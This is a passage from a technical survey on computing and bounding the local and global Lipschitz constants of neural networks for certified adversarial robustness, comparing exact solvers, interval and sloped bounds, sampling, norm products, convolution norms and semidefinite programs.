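
In the example network, the input is (3, 1) and each coordinate can move by up to 2. The first hidden unit is always active because its input lies between 1 and 5. The second unit's input lies between −5 and −1, so it is always inactive. The third unit's input lies between −1 and 3, so its state can change and it needs a variable a. The gradient of the margin over class 2 is (1, −a), and the solver maximises 1 + a. Since x₂ can be positive, a = 1 is allowed and the maximum is 2. This equals the global constant, so the certified radius in the max norm is again 1.

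At a kink, where z = 0, the constraints allow both values of a. If several units have kinks at the same input, the solver may combine their values into a gradient that occurs nowhere nearby, and its answer can then be too large. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this cannot happen for almost all choices of weights. The Euclidean norm poses a separate problem because it contains squares, which are not linear.

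The search takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. The solver splits the problem into parts by fixing some of the 0/1 variables. In each part that is still open, it lets the remaining variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. Its maximum is at least the true maximum for that part, because relaxing the variables removes none of the original choices. The largest value among the open parts and the gradients already found is therefore always an upper bound, and it falls as the search continues.

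A valid bound can still be too loose to be useful. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran LipMIP on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and stopped it after two minutes per image. Its bound averaged 14,219, more than four times the norm-product bound of 3,257, which takes almost no time to compute.

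### Bounding the gradient with intervals

Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a much faster method that skips the search. It works out which hidden units are fixed in the ball and assumes the worst case for each of the others separately.

For a network with one hidden layer, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. With w_k, b_k and v_k again standing for the input weights, bias and output weight of hidden unit k, the unit's input over a ball of radius R around x₀ lies between

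l_k = w_k · x₀ + b_k − R‖w_k‖ and u_k = w_k · x₀ + b_k + R‖w_k‖,

where ‖w_k‖ is the dual norm. An active unit adds v_k w_k to the gradient, as before, and an undecided unit may or may not, so entry i of the gradient lies between

lower_i = sum over active k of v_k w_ki + sum over undecided k of min(0, v_k w_ki)

and

upper_i = sum over active k of v_k w_ki + sum over undecided k of max(0, v_k w_ki).

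Let U_i be the larger of |lower_i| and |upper_i|. The local constant is at most the dual norm of the vector U, because increasing the absolute values of a vector's entries never reduces its norm. In the example network at (3, 1) with R = 2, only the third unit is undecided. The first entry of the gradient is 1 and the second lies between −1 and 0, so U = (1, 1) and the bound is √2, which equals the local constant.

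The bound becomes loose when undecided units depend on one another. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its constant is 1. In a ball that contains 0, both units are undecided, and each may add 0 or 1 to the slope. The interval calculation therefore allows slopes from 0 to 2 and returns a bound of 2, although exactly one unit is active at every input other than 0.

Deeper networks compound this error. The calculation works backwards through the layers and bounds the gradient arriving at each hidden unit by an interval [L, U]. An undecided unit multiplies this gradient by either 0 or 1, so the calculation must widen the interval to include 0. RecurJac, a 2019 successor to Fast-Lip, bounds the gradient recursively and uses such an interval when the arriving gradient can have either sign.

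Shi and colleagues showed that sloped lines give a tighter bound than a fixed interval. If the arriving gradient J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the fixed interval allows the product to be anything in that range, whatever J is. Shi and colleagues instead bound the product between the lines 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75. When J = 1, the true product is either 0 or 1, and these lines allow values from −0.25 to 1.25. Keeping J in the formula also preserves its link to the other layers, so contributions can partly cancel when added. The improvement needs at least two hidden layers, because with one the arriving gradient is a fixed output weight.

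Shi and colleagues measured how much this helps in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. For each of several networks, they averaged max-norm bounds over 100 test images. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks below have six layers.

| Network | Norm product | RecurJac's relaxation | Sloped lines | Time per image, sloped lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
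| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The sloped lines give bounds about 350 times smaller than the norm product on CIFAR-10 and about 3,500 times smaller on TinyImageNet, but these bounds are still too large to certify much. With a constant of 1,049,448 for each logit, a margin of 10 gives a max-norm radius of about 0.000005. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel is far larger, at 1/255 (about 0.004) when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

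The difficulty of computing or bounding the local constant depends as much on the size of the ball as on the method. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, note that bound propagation becomes uninformative on large regions, but that the local constant can be computed to any accuracy in polynomial time when the radius is small enough. In the simplest case, no hidden unit changes state within the ball, and one gradient gives the exact constant. Semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices, also have local versions. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) describes one whose computation grows linearly with depth and whose bounds approach the exact constant in small regions.

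### Splitting the ball

Branch-and-bound uses fast interval bounds to reach an exact answer. It splits the region into pieces in which fewer units are undecided, and bounds each piece separately. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), one split at x = 0 is enough. Only the first unit is active where x is positive, and only the second where x is negative. The slope is 1 on both pieces, so the larger of the two bounds is 1, which is the true constant.

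The algorithm in *LipBaB* repeats this step. It keeps a list of pieces, each with its interval bound, and always splits the piece with the largest bound. It picks an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one and cuts the piece where that unit switches on. It then uses linear programs to check that each part contains some input and to find other units that the cut has decided. The search ends when the piece with the largest bound has no undecided units. The network is affine on that piece, so its bound is an actual gradient norm, and no other piece can have a larger one.

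This works for any p-norm, because each finished piece requires only the norm of one fixed gradient or matrix. If the region contains m linear regions, the algorithm creates at most 2m − 1 pieces, and usually far fewer, because it never splits a piece whose bound is already low enough. Stopping early also gives a valid upper bound, because the largest bound still on the list holds for every remaining piece.

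An algorithm can bound the constant quickly but may need much longer to compute it exactly. For a network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and three logits, one algorithm bounded the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the logit vector over a box with sides of 0.1. Its first bound, 139.8, took 0.2 seconds. The bound fell to 30.7 after 19 seconds, and the algorithm reached the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds.

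Shi and colleagues added splitting to their sloped bounds. On the fully connected MNIST network, this reduced the average bound from 688 to 397 and raised the time from 5 to 52 seconds per image. On a convolutional MNIST network, it reduced the bound only from 5,473 to 5,459 in 60 seconds. The convolutional network has so many undecided units that a minute of splitting settles too few of them to tighten the bound much.

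Exact computation remains limited to small networks. In Shi and colleagues' tests on synthetic data with 16 inputs, LipMIP took 16 seconds on a three-layer network with 32 units in each hidden layer, but did not finish in 1,000 seconds with 64. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025), Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues gave LipMIP one minute on untrained networks, and it handled up to 192 hidden units, in three layers of 64.

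The number of units alone predicts the running time poorly. Nazarov and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. LipMIP took 6 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each, but had not finished after two minutes on a network with three hidden layers of 8 units each.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extended LipBaB from ReLUs to any continuous piecewise linear unit, including units that sort their inputs. Computing the global Euclidean constant of a ReLU network with 44 hidden units, trained on bicycle-hire data, took almost 11 hours (39,283 seconds). The same computation for a ReLU network with 48 hidden units, trained on wine-quality data, had not finished after 12 hours.

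Splittgerber also measured how much time a smaller region saves. A counterpart the same size as the wine-quality network sorted pairs of values instead of using ReLUs.

| Range of each input | Time | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 5.1 s | 3.32 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 40.4 s | 3.61 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 136 s | 4.12 |
| −1 to 1 | 365 s | 4.23 |
| unlimited | 377 s | 4.23 |

Computing the constant over the smallest box took about a seventieth of the time required for the global constant. The constant for that box was 21% smaller, which would make a certified radius about 27% larger if the box is large enough not to cap it.

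### Sampling gradients

The gradient at one input is quick to compute even for a very large network, so one can sample many inputs from the ball and take the largest gradient norm. This gives only a lower bound on the constant, because the sample may miss the steepest region.

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tries to correct for this shortfall. It draws many batches of inputs and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits these maxima with an extreme-value distribution that has a finite upper limit, and uses that limit as its estimate of the local constant. Dividing the margin by the estimate gives a robustness score. Luo and colleagues classify the method as an estimate without a formal certificate.

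Ian Goodfellow criticized CLEVER in a 2018 note, *Gradient masking causes CLEVER to overestimate adversarial perturbation size*. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are tiny or misleading near the input even though a harmful perturbation exists. It was already known to defeat attacks that follow the gradient, and Goodfellow showed that it also makes CLEVER's estimates too large.

Sampling gradients can miss a steep drop in the margin, even with only one input. Suppose the margin equals 1 up to x = 0.5, falls to −1 by x = 0.501, and stays there, a shape that two ReLU units can produce. The slope during the drop is −2,000, but the drop takes up only 0.05% of the interval from −1 to 1, so 1,000 random points all miss it with a probability of about 61%. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and fitting a distribution to them gives an estimated constant of 0. The resulting score would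 indicate that the prediction at x = 0 is stable throughout the interval, although the prediction changes just beyond 0.5. More samples would catch this drop but could still miss a narrower one.

Ordinary training can also leave steep regions that sampling misses. On the network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Nazarov and colleagues sampled 150,000 gradients uniformly and got a value 21% below the exact constant. Concentrating samples where gradients were large or varied widely still gave a value 17% too low. The uniform sampling took 12 seconds, twice as long as LipMIP took to compute the exact constant. On a network with only 8 hidden units, 5,000 samples came within 0.01% of the exact constant.

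Sampling scales further than exact computation, reaching 704 hidden units in the one-minute test on untrained networks. It can show how loose an upper bound might be, and a sampled gradient can give branch-and-bound a starting lower bound. Splittgerber found that this starting bound saved memory on one network but did not reduce the number of steps.

### Comparing the methods with the exact constant

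LipMIP made it possible to measure the errors of the faster methods. In 2020 Jordan and Dimakis compared these methods on networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 units and two outputs. The region was a max-norm ball of radius 0.1. They repeated the test over the whole unit cube on networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, trained on synthetic data. The errors below are relative to the exact constant.

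| Method | Type of result | Digits: time | Digits: error | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 39 s | 0 |
| LipMIP with all variables relaxed | upper bound | 0.226 s | +39% | 0.030 s | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP, a semidefinite program | upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| Norm product | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |
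| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.334 s | −42% | 0.297 s | −33% |

On the digits, Fast-Lip was about 35,000 times faster than LipMIP, but its bound was 63% too high, which would shrink a certified radius by 39%. The norm product would shrink it by 68%. Part of the norm product's loss comes from converting it to the max norm, which Jordan and Dimakis did by multiplying it by the square root of the number of inputs.

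On the synthetic data, Fast-Lip's excess rose to 388%. The unit cube is a large region in which many hidden units can switch, so the intervals are wide. LipSDP, which does not rely on such intervals, gave the tightest upper bound on this data.

CLEVER's estimate of the constant was too low on the digits and too high on the synthetic data. An estimate 37% below the true constant makes the radius about 59% too large, and the output doesn't show whether the estimate is too low or too high.

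### The cost recurs for every input

A local constant applies only within the ball around its input, so unlike a global constant, it must be recomputed for each new input. At 69 seconds per image, LipMIP would take eight days to process a test set of 10,000 images. For the same number of images, the sloped bounds on the CIFAR-10 network would take about three and a half days at 30 seconds each, and Fast-Lip on the small digit network would take 20 seconds in total.

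These totals assume one computation per image. Searching for the best R multiplies them, and so does running LipMIP separately for each rival class. LipMIP's running time also varies between inputs. In the digit test, its standard deviation was 70 seconds, as large as the average. A system that certifies predictions as they arrive would therefore need a time limit, and would have to accept the upper bound the solver had reached by then.

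### Training networks to have tight local bounds

Undecided hidden units make local bounds loose and slow to compute, so one remedy is to train networks that have fewer of them or depend on them less. A related aim is to train for a small constant, but a training method's effect on the constant is hard to predict. When Jordan and Dimakis tracked the exact constant during training on a synthetic dataset, it was larger with a penalty on large weights than without one. Adversarial training reduced it the most.

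In 2021, Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU an upper limit that the network learns during training, according to *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025). The unit's output is then constant when its input is below zero or above the limit. If its input stays in one of these ranges throughout the ball, the unit adds nothing to the gradient, and a local bound can leave out its weights. In the example network at (3, −2.9), the second and third units are off throughout the ball of radius 2.9. Without them, the first layer has one row of length 1 and the margin has one output weight of 1, so even the norm product equals the exact local constant, 1.

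Han and Kim use linearity grafting, which replaces some of the ReLUs with linear functions γz + ω, with learned γ and ω. A linear unit has the same slope everywhere, so it is never undecided and adds no error to the bound. Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 to reduce the number of undecided units, and mainly replaced those that had little effect on the output. Han and Kim instead try to replace the units that loosen the bound most. They score each unit by the width of its input interval times the largest weight connecting it to the selected units in the next layer. In every layer but the last, they graft the top 15% by this score, chosen from the 80% of units that are most often undecided.

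The network is adversarially trained both before and after the grafting. An extra penalty pushes the remaining units towards being always active or always inactive. Han and Kim report that the resulting local constants are comparable to those of networks trained specifically for certification. Their largest network had 17 million parameters, far too many to compute the constant exactly.

Han and Kim state as a lemma that replacing an undecided ReLU with a linear function of slope at most 1 never increases the local constant. This is false. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x) is zero everywhere, so its constant is 0, but replacing the first ReLU with x/2 gives x/2 − max(0, x), whose constant is 1/2. For a network with one hidden layer, the replacement never increases the interval bound if the slope is between 0 and 1, because the grafted unit's contribution lies inside the old interval. The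 case for grafting therefore rests on the bounds measured after training.

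## How is the product of the layers' norms computed, and how loose is it?

The norm product multiplies one number per layer to give a global bound, which does not have to be recomputed for every input. It takes the least computation of any such bound. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples. Finding the numbers can take under a second even for a network with 152 layers. The product may exceed the true constant by a factor of 1.4 or by a factor of thousands, depending on the network's depth and training.

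### Combining the constants of the parts

Three rules cover most architectures. If f and g have Lipschitz constants of at most L₁ and L₂, then

- the composition f(g(x)) has a constant of at most L₁ · L₂,
- the sum f(x) + g(x) has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂,
- the concatenation (f(x), g(x)) has a Euclidean constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

In a composition, g stretches a distance by at most L₂, and f then stretches the result by at most L₁. The sum rule follows from the triangle inequality, and the concatenation rule follows from Pythagoras' theorem. All three bounds can be loose, because f and g may be steepest at different places or in incompatible directions. The example network's logits |x₁| and max(0, x₂) each have constant 1, so the concatenation rule gives a bound of √2 for the logit vector, whose true constant is 1.

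Tsuzuku and colleagues derived bounds for the common layers of image classifiers. In *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, Luo (2025) adds several more and corrects some published values.

| Layer | Bound on its Euclidean constant |
|---|---|
| Dense, Wx + b | spectral norm of W |
| Convolution | spectral norm of the matrix it applies |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | about 1.13 |
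| Batch normalisation | largest value of \|γ\| / √(σ² + ε) over the channels |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 |
| Average pooling, separate h × w windows | 1/√(hw) |
| Residual block, x + φ(x) | 1 + the constant of φ |

Biases don't appear in the product because adding a fixed vector leaves all distances unchanged. If pooling windows overlap and an input entry can fall into up to n of them, the bound grows by a factor of √n.

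Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a learned factor γ and divides it by the channel's standard deviation, with a small ε to prevent division by zero. After training these numbers are fixed, so the layer is linear, and one can merge it with the preceding convolution and compute a single norm for both. That norm is never larger than the product of the two separate norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that earlier training methods penalised the convolutions' weights but ignored batch normalisation, which could then cancel the penalty's effect.

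A residual block computes x + φ(x), so its bound is 1 + L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of φ. Two blocks in a row have a bound of (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) = 1 + L₁ + L₂ + L₁L₂, with one term for each path through the skip connections. Luo proves that, for any feedforward network with skips, multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products gives a bound. This sum grows quickly with depth. Fifty blocks whose inner constants are only 0.5 have a bound of 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million. The bound can also be loose for a single block. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block outputs x/2, so its constant is 1/2, but the bound is 3/2.

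### The norm of one matrix

For a dense layer, the standard method is power iteration. It starts with a random vector u and repeats two steps:

1. Compute v = Wu and scale v to length 1.
2. Compute u = Wᵀv and scale u to length 1.

The length of Wu is the current estimate of the spectral norm. Each round multiplies the part of u along the i-th singular direction by σᵢ², the square of that direction's singular value. So u turns toward the direction with the largest singular value, quickly if σ₂ is well below σ₁ and slowly if the two are close. The estimate is almost always slightly too small, which matters for certificates.

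Each round multiplies once by W and once by Wᵀ. Neither multiplication requires constructing the matrix, because the gradient of ½‖Wu‖² with respect to u is WᵀWu, and any deep-learning library can compute that gradient from the layer's code. The weights change little between training steps, so Tsuzuku and colleagues keep u from the previous step and run only one round per step. This adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch.

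Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed an alternative that approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix G by GᵀG, then does the same to the result, and so on. After t − 1 replacements, take the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm) and raise it to the power 2^(1−t). The result equals

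(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t),

which is never less than σ₁ and approaches it very fast, because the exponent doubles at each step. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) extends the proof from the Frobenius norm to other matrix norms.

The example network's first weight matrix has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Its singular values are √2 and 1, so its norm is about 1.4142. Starting power iteration from the direction (1, 1) gives these values:

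| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2247 | 1.7321 |
| 2 | 1.3416 | 1.4953 |
| 3 | 1.3933 | 1.4250 |
| 4 | 1.4088 | 1.4146 |
| 5 | 1.4128 | 1.4142 |

On random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues needed fewer than 15 Gram steps for full numerical convergence, while power iteration typically took more than 2,000 rounds and sometimes 5,000. Each Gram step takes more computation than a round of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. It also requires the matrix in explicit form.

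### Why convolutions need their own methods

A convolution is a linear map defined by a small set of shared weights, called the kernel, but its matrix is large. With 64 channels on a 56-by-56 grid, the matrix has 200,704 rows and as many columns, or about 40 billion entries.

A common shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and compute the norm of that. This gives the constant for a single patch of the image. The patches overlap, however, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that

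reshaped norm ≤ convolution norm ≤ √n · reshaped norm,

where n is the largest number of patches that share a pixel. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9, so the shortcut can be too small by a factor of 3.

A one-dimensional kernel with weights (−1, 2, −1), for example, reshapes to a single row with Euclidean norm √6 ≈ 2.45. Each input entry lies in three patches, so the upper bound is √3 · √6 ≈ 4.24. The true norm on a long signal that wraps around at the ends is 4, because the kernel turns the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1, … into 4, −4, 4, −4, ….

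The alternating signal is a wave, and a wrap-around convolution with one channel only multiplies each wave by a number, here 2 − 2cos θ for a wave of frequency θ. With m input and m output channels, the number becomes an m × m matrix. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved that the singular values of the whole layer are those of all these small matrices together. Two lines of code can compute them, using a Fourier transform of the kernel and then a singular value decomposition at each frequency. For an n × n grid, the running time is of the order n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing the full matrix. In the 64-channel case above, that is about nine million times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) reduces the running time further, to linear time, with a local version of the Fourier analysis.

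Most real networks pad images with zeros instead of wrapping them around. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) on 32 positions, the norm is 3.991 with zero padding and 4 with wrapping. On three positions, wrapping underestimates the zero-padded norm, giving 3 instead of 3.41, because so short a signal cannot contain the alternating wave. Adding a border of zeros before wrapping restores a valid upper bound, since the zero-padded convolution is then part of the larger one. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) states that the wrap-around approximation can have large errors for other types of convolution. For kernels that move several pixels at a time, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no known practical way to list all the singular values and uses power iteration to compute the largest.

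Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency. They compared the resulting products of the layers' norms with a reference product for networks trained on ImageNet. They computed the reference with 100 rounds of power iteration on each zero-padded convolution. The table gives each method's product divided by the reference, with the running time in brackets.

| Network | Gram iteration | Full Fourier decomposition | Four reshaped kernels | Closed formula |
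|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 (0.10 s) | 1.14 (525 s) | 23.9 (0.47 s) | 4.9 × 10⁹ (0.03 s) |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 (0.04 s) | 1.47 (185 s) | 87.9 (0.50 s) | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ (0.04 s) |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 (0.26 s) | 1.92 (725 s) | 84,000 (2.05 s) | 2.9 × 10⁹⁶ (0.12 s) |

Small errors in the layer norms compound when the norms are multiplied. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, and an average excess of 28% in each makes the product 24 times too large. Gram iteration matches the result of the full decomposition thousands of times faster, so computing time is no longer an obstacle to finding the layer norms of these networks.

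Some of the later research on convolution norms is for optimisers, which use the norms to scale weight updates. *Muon-C* (2026) evaluates the norm only at selected frequencies, and proves that for 3 × 3 kernels this gives a smaller worst-case error than using the norm of the reshaped kernel. *Tensorion* (2026) uses a bound by Grishina and colleagues (2025), which is the kernel's tensor spectral norm times the square root of the kernel's area. The tensor norm never exceeds the reshaped kernel's norm, so this bound is at least as tight as the reshaped kernel's norm times the same factor.

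### Where the product goes wrong

Even when each layer's norm is exact, the product of the norms can be far from the network's constant. In the example network, the second weight matrix has rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Its norm is √2, as is the first matrix's, so the norm-product bound for the logit vector is 2, although the true constant is 1. Using this bound reduces the certified radius at (3, 1) from 1.41 to 2/(√2 · 2) ≈ 0.71.

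Tsuzuku and colleagues' variant, which uses row differences, gives a slightly tighter bound. The margin over class 2 has output weights (1, 1, −1), of length √3, so its bound is √3 · √2 ≈ 2.45 and the radius is 2/2.45 ≈ 0.82.

The bound is loose here because of how the network computes |x₁|, as max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁). The first layer turns x₁ into the pair (x₁, −x₁), which is √2 times as long. The second layer adds the two entries, which stretches the pair by at most another √2, when the entries are equal. The product of the norms would be exact only if the second layer received equal entries at full length, which never happens. Before the ReLUs, the entries have opposite signs, so they would cancel if both units were active. After the ReLUs, one entry is zero.

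Repeating this construction can make the bound arbitrarily loose. Taking the absolute value K times still gives |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of the norms is 2^K, which is over a billion when K is 30.

The product bound also gets looser with depth in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 units per hidden layer on data with two inputs, where a fine grid search finds the steepest gradient fairly reliably.

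| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip | Steepest gradient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is 5 times the steepest gradient at four layers and over 1,100 times at ten.

### Keeping neighbouring layers together

SeqLip, the method in the third column, is Scaman and Virmaux's attempt to recover some of this loss. For a network with one hidden layer, it computes

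max over s of ‖W₂ diag(s) W₁‖,

where s has one entry between 0 and 1 for each hidden unit, standing for the slope of its activation function. For |x|, W₂ diag(s) W₁ is s₁ − s₂, which is at most 1 in absolute value, so the bound is exact. It is also exact for the example network's logit vector, and restores the radius of 1.41.

In a deeper network, each inner weight matrix lies between two activation layers. SeqLip uses the matrix's singular value decomposition to split it between them, with the square root of each singular value going to each side. It then solves one maximisation per activation layer and multiplies the results. For the stacked absolute values, every factor is 1, so SeqLip returns the correct constant, 1, for any K.

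The gain is larger when the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most are poorly aligned. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the gain for an ideal case in which each matrix has one dominant singular value and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers are random. Each activation layer then reduces the bound by a factor of π, which would make it about 97 times smaller for five weight matrices. The improvement in the table is at most a factor of 8.

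The maximum over s is hard to find. Scaman and Virmaux tried every on-off pattern for layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers they used a greedy search, which may miss the maximum, and they kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. Both shortcuts can make the result too small, so in practice SeqLip gives an estimate rather than an upper bound. The greedy search came within 1% of the maximum wherever they could check. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the norm product was 36.2 million and the SeqLip estimate was 5.45 million.

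Even an exact maximum over s can exceed the Lipschitz constant, because it includes patterns that no input produces. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the maximum is 2, as in the interval calculation, but the Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Can training close the gap?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that the norm product, rather than the Lipschitz constant itself, restricts what a network can learn. They first showed that if inputs of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of c/2. For 95% of MNIST digits, the nearest digit with a different label is at least 4.06 away, so a radius of about 2 is possible in principle.

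They then proved a limit on ReLU networks when the max norm measures distance. It applies to the network's output along a line through the input space, parametrized so that no input coordinate changes faster than the parameter. If the norm product is k, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most 2k. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so no ReLU network can compute |x| with a norm product below 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and n turns needs a product of at least n + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The sine function would need an infinite product.

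Huster and colleagues extend the limit to Euclidean distance using the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞, which is false. For example, a column of two ones has a Euclidean norm of √2 and a max norm of 1. The Euclidean limit of 2 still holds for |x| and one hidden layer. The units active far to the right must contribute a total slope of 1, and those active far to the left must contribute a total slope of −1. The product of the two layers' norms is at least the sum of the absolute contributions, which is at least 2.

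In their experiments, penalising the norm product on MNIST enlarged the certified radii at first. A stronger penalty reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the radii, on both the training data and new digits. This suggests that the networks were too restricted to fit the data, rather than merely failing to generalise.

Tsuzuku and colleagues reported a contrasting result in the same year. When they built the bound into the training loss of a network with two convolutional and two dense layers, the ratio of the bound to the largest gradient they found fell from about 40 to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 with which their attack fooled the ordinarily trained network.

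These findings are compatible because training against the norm product moves the network towards functions, and ways of computing them, for which the bound is nearly tight. It doesn't tighten the bound on a fixed function. Huster and colleagues' theorem describes the functions that this training excludes.

Kuang and colleagues take up the argument for the norm product in 2026. They list four reasons why it can be loose:

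- **Dead units.** The function max(0, −1000 · max(0, 1000x)) is always 0, but its norm product is a million.
- **Biases.** The product ignores them, although they determine which units are steep at the same input. Ten ramps of slope 1, each the difference of two ReLUs, have a combined slope of 10 if they coincide and 1 if they follow one another. The norm product is 20 in both cases.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying a ReLU's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number changes the norm product but not the function.
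- **Uneven singular values.** A chain of linear layers whose overall effect is the identity has a norm product of 1 only if no layer stretches one direction more than another.

Scaling is easy to correct after training. In the example network, multiplying the third unit's input weight by √2 and dividing its output weights by √2 lowers the bound on the margin over class 2 from 2.45 to 2.24 and raises the radius at (3, 1) from 0.82 to 0.89. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best scaling of all units and reduced the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method, gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so scaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction.

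For training, they penalise the norm product and raise or lower the penalty until the product meets a target. They also replace each ReLU with a pair of outputs, λ cos(z/λ) and λ sin(z/λ), where λ is learned. The squared slopes of the pair always add to 1, so no unit can go dead. A weighted sum of the sine and cosine can also shift a wave sideways without a bias. Huster and colleagues' limit applies to ReLUs but not to this network, which can compute sin x with a norm product of 1.

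On MNIST, this sine-cosine network had the lowest training loss at seven of ten targets between 10 and 100, compared with four designs that guarantee the bound through their weights. At a target of 100, plain ReLUs with the same penalty also beat all four designs, but at a target of 10 their loss was six times that of the sine-cosine network. A penalty on the simple product is therefore competitive when the target is high, and the choice of activation matters when it is low. Test accuracy differed little, though, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79% across all methods and targets.

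### Attention has no finite global constant

The product rule requires every layer to have a finite Lipschitz constant, but standard dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, does not have one. For each element of a sequence, called a token, attention computes a weighted average of values derived from all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of inner products between tokens. Larger tokens make the weights more sensitive to small changes and also make the averaged values differ more from each other, and these two effects multiply.

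An example with three one-dimensional tokens, 0, t and −t, and all learned weights equal to 1 shows this. The first token's inner product with each token is 0, so all three get an attention weight of 1/3 and the first token's output is 0. If the first token moves slightly, its output changes at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. Luo credits the general theorem to Kim and colleagues (2021).

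The constant is finite on any bounded set of inputs. Luo quotes a bound by Castin and colleagues (2024) for sequences inside a ball around zero. When the ball is large, the bound grows with the square of the radius and the square root of the sequence length. A norm product for a transformer therefore needs either a limit on the size of the inputs to each attention layer or a different form of attention.

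## How much tighter are semidefinite programs, and how far do they scale?

The norm product treats every layer separately, so it ignores what one layer's output implies about the next. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) bounds all the layers together with one semidefinite program, LipSDP. On one random network with 25 layers of 60 units, its bound is over 13,000 times smaller than the norm product, and it is still a global upper bound. Computing it takes polynomial time, but that time grows with roughly the cube of the number of hidden units, and most later research tries to reduce it.

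### One inequality per hidden unit

Take two inputs that differ by Δx. The input of hidden unit k then differs by Δz_k = w_k · Δx, and its output differs by some amount Δh_k. Between any two points, the slope of a ReLU is at least 0 and at most 1, so Δh_k lies between 0 and Δz_k. This is the same as saying

Δh_k (Δz_k − Δh_k) ≥ 0,

because the two factors can never have opposite signs. If a unit's input rises from −1 to 2, for example, its output rises from 0 to 2, and the product is 2 · (3 − 2) = 2. The inequality also holds for other activations with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

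LipSDP gives each unit a multiplier t_k ≥ 0 and adds up the weighted inequalities. For a pairwise margin with output weights v and one hidden layer, the margin changes by v · Δh. Suppose that some L and some multipliers satisfy

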